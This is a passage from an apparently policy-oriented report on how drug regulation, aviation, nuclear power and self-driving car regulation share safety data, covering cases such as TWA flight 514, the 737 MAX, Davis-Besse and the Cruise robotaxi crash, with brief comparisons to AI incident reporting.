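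In the US, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website. Results are usually due one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main measure. Violators face fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026).

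European rules go further in some respects. An EU regulation that has applied since January 2022 requires sponsors to post a summary of results and a version for lay readers, normally within a year of a trial's end. Under a separate policy from 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes the much longer clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval, though it suspended most of this work for almost five years around its move from London.

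Many sponsors missed the American deadline for reporting trial results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito and colleagues followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. They found that 41 percent reported on time and 64 percent had reported by September 2019. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

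The latest official figure is somewhat better. In spring 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of the trials that very probably fall under the law had no results on the site. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out, the agency did not disclose what period it had examined. The FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but results can also be missing because of neglect. The trials also included publicly funded ones, and some recipients of the reminders may have submitted results that had not yet passed the website's quality check.

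The FDA has hardly used its power to punish. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026 the agency's own list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fines against the eight recipients of formal notices. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the agency could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and to fine sponsors who still refused to comply. The agency declined to commit to fines but began publishing its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

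### Patient-level data, privacy and commercial value

Researchers need the records of individual patients to find mislabelled events like those in Study 329, which summaries would not have exposed. Since 2013, GSK and other companies have offered such records through online platforms. A researcher typically submits an analysis plan and, if the reviewers approve it, works on the data through a secure remote connection. Le Noury and colleagues sent GSK their plan in October 2013, and the company approved it about five weeks later.

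Companies object that sharing these records endangers patients' privacy. This is a serious concern, because age, hospital, rare illness and treatment dates can together identify someone without a name. Platforms respond by removing or blurring such details, forbidding attempts to identify anyone, and preventing downloads. These precautions slow research and can remove details that matter, such as the exact date of a side effect. But privacy is no reason to withhold a trial's average results. Patients also have an interest in publication, since they accepted the risks of a trial partly so that others could learn from it.

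The commercial objection is that rivals could use a company's reports to win approval for their own versions of a drug, or to learn how the company designs its trials. Periods of exclusive use, like those in US pesticide law, can address much of the first concern. PTC Therapeutics tried to keep a clinical study report on its muscular dystrophy drug confidential, but the EU's highest court ruled in January 2020 that such reports are not automatically confidential. A company that wants to withhold a passage has to explain specifically how releasing it would cause commercial harm.

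## Aviation: confidential reports and pooled data

Airlines have less reason than drug companies to hide safety findings from their rivals, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. But in 1974 American airlines had no regular way to pass on a warning.

On 1 December that year, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 miles away. The captain thought this meant they could descend straight to 1,800 feet, although the minimum altitude on that part of the route was 3,400 feet. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

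About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realised how low they had been only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. United had recently begun letting its pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment, and the crew reported theirs. The National Transportation Safety Board's 1975 accident report (online as NTSB 2022) describes the airline's response. United contacted the control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would clear later flights closer to the airport and watch them on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly, so it did not send any recommended changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. United then warned its own crews, but NASA's *From There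 to Here, With Your Support* (1996) notes that there was no generally accepted way to warn crews outside the company.

The FAA had received broader warnings too. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In 1970 TWA itself wrote that unclear clearances could be disastrous. The FAA issued a cautionary notice to controllers that December but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to clear up the confusion among the causes of the crash, so poor communication between airlines was only part of the problem. Witnesses also told the investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

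### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme, but pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised this and asked NASA, the US space agency, to act as a neutral third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and grants immunity to people who report. Some proposals for reporting AI incidents now use ASRS as a model.

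A pilot who descends below the assigned altitude and corrects the mistake before anyone is hurt can report it to NASA on a form, with a name and telephone number on a separate identification strip. NASA's analysts, who include pilots and retired controllers, read the report and can call the pilot with questions. They alert the authorities if the hazard is urgent. FAA's *AC 00-46E* explains that NASA then returns the strip to the pilot and deletes anything that could identify the people involved. The analysts combine reports of the same event and add them to a public database. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, dispatchers and drone operators can report in the same way.

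The FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) prohibits the agency from using a report in an enforcement case unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The agency could still record a violation if it learned of the pilot's mistake from radar or a controller, but it would not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence. According to NASA, the pilot must also have filed the report within ten days and have had no violations in the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so the system mainly protects people who report near misses.

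This immunity lets some careless pilots escape punishment by filling in a form. In return, the authorities hear about many mistakes they would otherwise never have discovered. NASA received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its monthly safety bulletin, *CALLBACK*. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

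Each report gives only the reporter's account, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more people have decided to report.

### Reports to airlines and data from flight recorders

Because NASA can warn an airline about a hazard but cannot rewrite its checklists or retrain its crews, many airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each employee's report and decides whether to accept it and what the airline should fix. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for disciplinary action, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure.

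Controllers have a similar programme. With the airlines' agreement, officials can match a pilot's account of an event with the controller's. This is useful when each misunderstood what the other intended, as on flight 514.

Airlines also download data from flight recorders after routine flights, because pilots cannot report what they do not notice. This practice is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software searches the data for events such as steep descents, hard landings and collision warnings. If many crews descend too steeply at one airport, the airline can change its training or ask the FAA to change the procedure. The FAA cannot use data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

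### The national pool

One airline may see a rare problem only once or twice and dismiss it as bad luck. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched a pooled national database, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), so analysts could look for patterns across many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details from each company's data, combines the data and adds public information such as weather records.

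The pool grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250, including 45 airlines, by 2024. It drew on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Programme | Where the data come from | Who can see them | Main protection |
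|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone involved in aviation | Everyone, after NASA removes identifying details | The FAA cannot use reports for enforcement, except for crimes and accidents |
| ASAP | Airline employees | The airline, its review committee and ASIAS | No discipline based on accepted reports, and no public disclosure |
| FOQA | Flight recorders | The airline and ASIAS | No FAA enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
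| ASIAS | Participants' data and FAA records | Participants, mostly as combined figures | Identifying details removed, and outside access restricted |

A participating airline can use online dashboards to compare its record with combined figures from other airlines, but it cannot look up a particular rival's mistakes. It can also request special analyses and attend InfoShare, an invitation-only conference where companies discuss safety problems. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear on the dashboards, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

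Even the NTSB has limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request information only in connection with particular US airline accidents, and the ASIAS executive board must approve each request. The board must also approve anything from the pool that the NTSB wants to publish. These restrictions reassure companies that their data will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They also make it hard for outsiders to discover a danger that the participants have missed.

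### How much safer did sharing make flying?

The best-known figure comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government and industry representatives that studies accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them. CAST reported that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the fall to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

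ASIAS can explain very little of that improvement, because it launched only about a year before the period ended. Older reporting programmes and analyses of recorder data may have contributed more, since CAST could use what airlines had learned from them. But airlines adopted these programmes while also buying better aircraft and changing their training. No group of airlines made those other changes without sharing data, so there is no comparison group like the one in the mine-safety study.

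Warning systems that alert pilots when they are about to hit the ground are one rival explanation. The FAA ordered airlines to install them after the TWA crash. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* credits these systems and their successors with helping to reduce crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in every 20 million. That is a fall of at least 85 percent in one of the deadliest kinds of accident, although over a different period from CAST's figure.

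Major crashes are also too rare for their number to be a precise measure of safety. If an airline system averaged two a decade, about one decade in seven would by chance have none. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. ASIAS grew during that period, but the lack of crashes cannot show how many the pool prevented.

Counting incident reports does not solve the problem. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, concluded that its members' voluntary reports showed where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed. The case for sharing is strongest where somebody can trace a repair to a particular report, as when an airport replaced a confusing sign after pilots complained. ASRS had issued more than 2,500 alerts by 1996. Many probably led to similar repairs, but nobody can count how many accidents those repairs prevented.

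### The Boeing 737 MAX

Reporting programmes record what pilots, controllers and mechanics experience, so they are much less useful when the manufacturer knows about a danger that its customers have not yet encountered.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

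A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that Boeing had not shared the result of a 2012 simulator test with the FAA. In that test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem as similar as possible to older models, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying it.

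In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn still believed it operated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, so they left it out of their report on training. Manuals for US airlines also omitted it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

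On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out this step and the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, lost control and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. As with flight 514, one crew had survived a danger that the next crew did not know enough about. But the first crew could hardly have written a full report, because they did not know that MCAS existed.

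After the crash, Boeing told airlines about the system. In November an American captain complained to ASRS that the MAX manual was inadequate. The FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people.

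Concealment explains the first crash better than the second. By March 2019, regulators and airlines knew that MCAS could be dangerous, though pilots still had little training in dealing with it.

Better pooling among American airlines would probably not have prevented either crash, because the sensors seldom failed, the MAX was new, and both crashes happened abroad. The most useful evidence was in Boeing's test results. Granting immunity to employees who admit mistakes does little good if the company has decided that regulators do not need to know. Boeing's case resembles DuPont's more than United's, because the company selling the product also judged which facts were important. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA specified information about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also set penalties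 for withholding that information.

### The January 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. According to the NTSB, a helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below an airliner, and a helicopter further out over the river would have been even closer.

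Within weeks, the investigators had a count of close encounters from ASIAS. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other on 15,214 occasions. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced the figure in March (FlightGlobal, 2025).

Most of these encounters were not near collisions. The count came from radar, which does not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and was deliberately keeping clear of it, as the rules allowed. In 85 cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about one case for every 11,000 take-offs and landings, or roughly two a month.

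CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* (2025) counted 99 occasions in 2024, or about eight a month, when helicopters on the same routes came within 500 feet of an airliner. The investigators' average over seven years was lower, at 5.6 a month. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that estimates conflicted and that close encounters had no standard definition.

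Airline crews had also reported the danger, filing 85 ASAP reports about close calls with helicopters near Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024. These were about half a percent of all ASAP reports concerning the airport, so a reader who wasn't looking for helicopter incidents could easily have missed them.

One common measure even made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft is dangerously close. It did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not give these orders to landing aircraft below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms. The collision happened at about 300 feet. The system still gives a milder traffic warning at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save those warnings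 in their FOQA data. The analysts therefore had the least information about the part of the approach where the two routes were closest.

Access to the other data was uneven:

- The FAA had radar records, reports from controllers and software that flagged risky encounters. The software flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anybody had broken a rule.
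- PSA could see its own reports and recorder data, along with combined figures from ASIAS, but not the FAA's measurements of how close aircraft came to each other. It had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.
- The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters for safety. Its own near-miss system contained no reports from the area.

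Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off a collision warning in an airliner's cockpit.

Controllers at Reagan National had recognised this pattern before the accident. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or eliminating the section of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at places where collisions were most likely. The agency refused because its specifications for these charts used the term "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anybody had carried one out.

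The FAA's failure to act on its data was therefore worse than its failure to share it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the route's position, and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations, among the probable causes. The board also blames the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, an overworked control tower and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. ASIAS can identify a danger, but unlike the nuclear industry, it does not send peer inspectors to check whether its members have dealt with it.

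In March 2025, after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB has recommended that the agency define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. The FAA could do this without publishing confidential reports, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not the pilot is candid. Publishing the reports themselves may lead pilots to stop describing their mistakes. A public database would include many harmless encounters and might alarm passengers unnecessarily, though a clear definition would reduce that problem.

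Notifying operators takes less effort and raises fewer objections. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners near the airport.

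## Nuclear power: peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Unlike airlines, American nuclear companies inspect one another's operations. They started after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which, like the crash of flight 514, followed a near miss at another company.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Reactors of this type keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it does not boil. As the reactor lost water and pressure through the open valve, steam formed and pushed water into the tank where operators measured the level, so the gauge rose. The operators apparently trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the mistake had no serious consequences.

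Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, both investigated the incident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions. But the President's Commission that later studied the 1979 accident found that nobody told the utilities what operators should do. An engineer at one customer, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about the concern.

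On 28 March 1979, 13 months after the engineer's warning, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. Operators again believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

A warning from Babcock & Wilcox could have prevented the accident, but only if the right people at Three Mile Island had read it. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries sometimes took months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The industry needed somebody to send warnings and somebody to check that plants acted on them.

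### Inspections, ratings and event reports

Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit based in Atlanta. Its 22 members include every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Members' dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. Utilities also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

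INPO visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which usually involve 18 to 25 experts, alternate with visits by smaller teams. The inspectors, some of whom work at other companies' plants, watch crews respond to simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and management. They apply standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. The team often adds impressions it cannot fully document, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it affects the plant. A government inspector would find it harder to act on such impressions, because the company could challenge them in court.

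In INPO's early years, its president also showed chief executives every utility's latest ratings, by name, at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant had scored badly had to sit among people who knew it and whose own companies might suffer if the plant had an accident. INPO now describes an annual conference for chief executives without mentioning this practice, and it treats the details of a plant's evaluation as private even among members.

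A poor evaluation can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively. If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

Between visits, plants report dangerous events and equipment failures to a shared database. Preliminary reports of the most urgent kind are due within six business days, and other reports within 30 or 90 days. INPO looks for events that could happen at other plants and circulates reports on them. Every member must act on the recommendations in the two most serious classes of report, and inspectors check at the next visit whether it has.

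Under these rules, other utilities would probably have learned of the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse within weeks. They might not have learned of the engineer's warning, which was an internal memo at the manufacturer. Suppliers take part in INPO voluntarily, so a manufacturer could still keep such a memo to itself, as Boeing did with its 2012 simulator test.

### Why the companies police one another

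In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) argues that industry self-regulation can be remarkably effective, and calls INPO's model "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the position of nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. The public and Congress were unlikely to distinguish carefully between them, so an accident at a badly run plant could also close well-run ones.

Suppose each of 22 companies has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would shut down the whole industry. The chance of a shutdown in any year is then about 2.2 percent, and for any one company, about 95 percent of that risk comes from other companies' plants. If one company halves its own risk, the chance of a shutdown falls only to about 2.1 percent, but if it can get every company to do the same, the chance falls to 1.1 percent. A careful company therefore has good reason to pay for inspections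 of other companies' plants and to share what it knows with them.

The same figures show why companies need inspectors. A company that skips a repair saves its full cost, while the other 21 bear much of the added risk. Drug companies have less reason to police each other, because a doctor who stops prescribing one company's antidepressant may switch to another's.

However, a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep one another's failures quiet. If news of a badly run plant damages the whole industry, other companies will want the plant to improve but won't want the public to learn about its problems.

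### Performance since 1979

American reactors now run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s they produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. On a slightly different measure, the median plant was available to produce more than 93 percent by the end of 2024. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, and that far fewer plants receive its lower ratings.

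The improvement has not been steady. Emergency shutdowns of reactors, called scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level and says this is "proving to be challenging".

INPO does not deserve all the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong NRC, and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. Owners also earn more when their reactors run without interruption, so they would have tried to improve reliability even without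 INPO. Because every American operator joined INPO, researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison, whereas the mine-safety study had a comparison group.

Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant can run for longer because it fixes its pumps promptly or because it postpones an inspection that would require a shutdown.

### Critical Mass v. NRC

People who live near a nuclear plant can read the NRC's inspection reports but not INPO's. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly to inspectors only because they trust them to keep the information private. O'Neill makes the same argument for candour. It is plausible when a control-room operator is describing a colleague's mistake, but less convincing for the numerical rating, which doesn't include anything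 workers said.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, challenged this secrecy in court. INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on significant events at nuclear plants, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

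Under a 1974 precedent, an agency could call such information confidential only if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to get information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC struggled to meet the first condition because it admitted it could compel licensees to hand over the reports. A trial judge accepted its fallback argument that reports would be less candid, accurate and timely if they were compelled. In 1991 an appeals panel wanted evidence of this and asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO.

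The full appeals court then reheard the case and made that testimony unnecessary. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit voted seven to four to keep the old test for information that companies must supply but set an easier one for information they volunteer. An agency could withhold volunteered commercial information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The majority considered it common sense that companies would stop cooperating if the government broke its promises.

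Critical Mass objected that this rule would let agencies and companies conspire to keep information secret, by having companies volunteer what the agency had the power to demand. The group alleged that this had already happened, saying the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

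Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no court would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She added that the public needed the INPO reports to judge how well the NRC was doing its job. She cited a 1990 case in which a court had refused to let the FDA withhold animal tests and consumer complaints about silicone breast implants, which the manufacturer had submitted voluntarily. Companies rarely choose to publish such results, so the new rule would encourage agencies to keep similar ones secret.

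Ginsburg had the better argument on this record. The majority was right that a broken promise could end voluntary cooperation, but the NRC could then have required the reports by law. The court chose not to find out whether that would have made them less honest, which was the important question. It also protected whole reports from disclosure, although an account of which valve failed, and when, need not reveal what any employee said.

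The allegation about mandatory reporting fits how the NRC handled the assessment of plant management. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the NRC considered assessing how well companies managed their plants, but the industry resisted intrusive inspections, and the agency deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains that in 2019, in a dispute over grocery shops' sales data, the Court rejected the appeals court's whole framework, including the stricter test for information that companies must supply. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that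 this might make some companies more willing to share information with the government.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's cooling water contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Water leaking through the crack had left acid that ate through more than six inches of steel, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, still held back the high-pressure water.

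According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC inspectors found that signs of the corrosion dated from at least 1998 and that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to recognise it. The industry had enough information to expect the danger. Nozzles of this kind had cracked at a French plant in 1991, and American plants had for decades reported damage from leaking boric acid. In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered whether such leaks could badly corrode a reactor lid, and concluded that plants would notice the leaks in time.

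The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* judged the damage preventable and blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC for failing to follow up on what they knew. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which boric acid solutions corroded steel at up to four inches a year, but most of their colleagues did not. INPO's system for sharing experience had existed for more than 20 years by then, but it had not led the plant to clean and examine its reactor lid properly.

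INPO's report on the damage was confidential, but somebody leaked it to *The New York Times* in November 2002. In it, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned utilities that the problem could be more widespread, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). That warning also mattered to people living near other plants, but INPO had addressed it only to the industry. Because INPO doesn't publish its ratings, outsiders cannot readily check whether its inspectors had noticed the same attitude at Davis-Besse before 2002.

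Government inspectors had missed the corrosion too, so the case does not show that public regulation works better than peer review. But the NRC forced the inspection. In 2001, after serious cracks appeared at a similar plant, the agency asked the plants at greatest risk to examine their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the spring, and agreed to a February shutdown only after the NRC began preparing an order to require one.

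### Conditions that helped INPO succeed

INPO cannot order a shutdown, but its members know that the NRC can, and INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules it discovers. A company that resists its peers' advice therefore risks a much harsher inspection by the NRC. Without the NRC, INPO could do little about a member that would rather be suspended than pay for an expensive repair.

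The small number of members also helps. Twenty-two chief executives can know each other personally, and none of them can easily hide a bad plant in so small a group. Embarrassment would be a weaker sanction in an industry with thousands of firms.

The utilities also had little reason to fear that a rival would exploit their admissions, because most had a monopoly in their own area when they founded INPO. Some now compete to sell electricity and still share safety information, but customers seldom choose a supplier based on a reactor's safety record. The leading AI companies are also few, and some plan their own standards body, but they compete much more directly.

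INPO may soon have to manage more direct competition among its members, because it is recruiting companies that develop new kinds of reactor. TerraPower was the first to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. These companies compete to sell their designs, so one that admits a fault to the others could lose an order to them.

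## Self-driving cars: crash reports and trade secret claims

Self-driving car companies compete as directly as those reactor developers do and have never set up a body like INPO to inspect one another. Since 2021 they have had to report crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes most of what they file.

In June 2021 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order to 108 companies, including carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed at the same time but needs constant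 human supervision.

### What companies must report

A company must report a serious crash if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without the 30 seconds, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The time allowed for reporting begins even if the company has only seen an allegation in a lawsuit or a news story, so it cannot wait until it has confirmed the facts.

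NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the rules from June 2025:

| | Original rules | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or an injured or struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day and update it after ten | Report within five days and update it only if there is important new information |
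| Driver-assistance crashes in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needs towing | Report within one day | No report |
| Minor crashes of automated cars | Monthly report for any damage | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

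One of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the crash reporting programme. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it but complained that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the 2025 rules unchanged and said it planned to make them a permanent regulation. The current order runs until April 2028.

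NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because they would create extra work for companies. If a robotaxi stops a foot short of a child, the database will contain no record of it. In aviation, pilots can report near misses to NASA.

NHTSA puts the reports online and updates them monthly. A company may claim confidentiality for only three answers: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within the conditions for which the company designed it, and the written description of the crash. The agency told companies in advance that it gave "no assurance" of secrecy for anything else. Given *Monsanto* and the 2019 ruling on grocery sales data, that warning makes it harder for a company to argue that the government broke a promise.

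The written description is often the most useful part of a crash report. A company that wants to withhold it must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a justification. But the public files leave out whatever a company claims is confidential, even if NHTSA has not yet decided whether the claim is valid.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

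Much of what is known about Cruise's response comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the review does not cover GM's internal discussions. The review is still valuable because it quotes many messages that embarrassed the clients.

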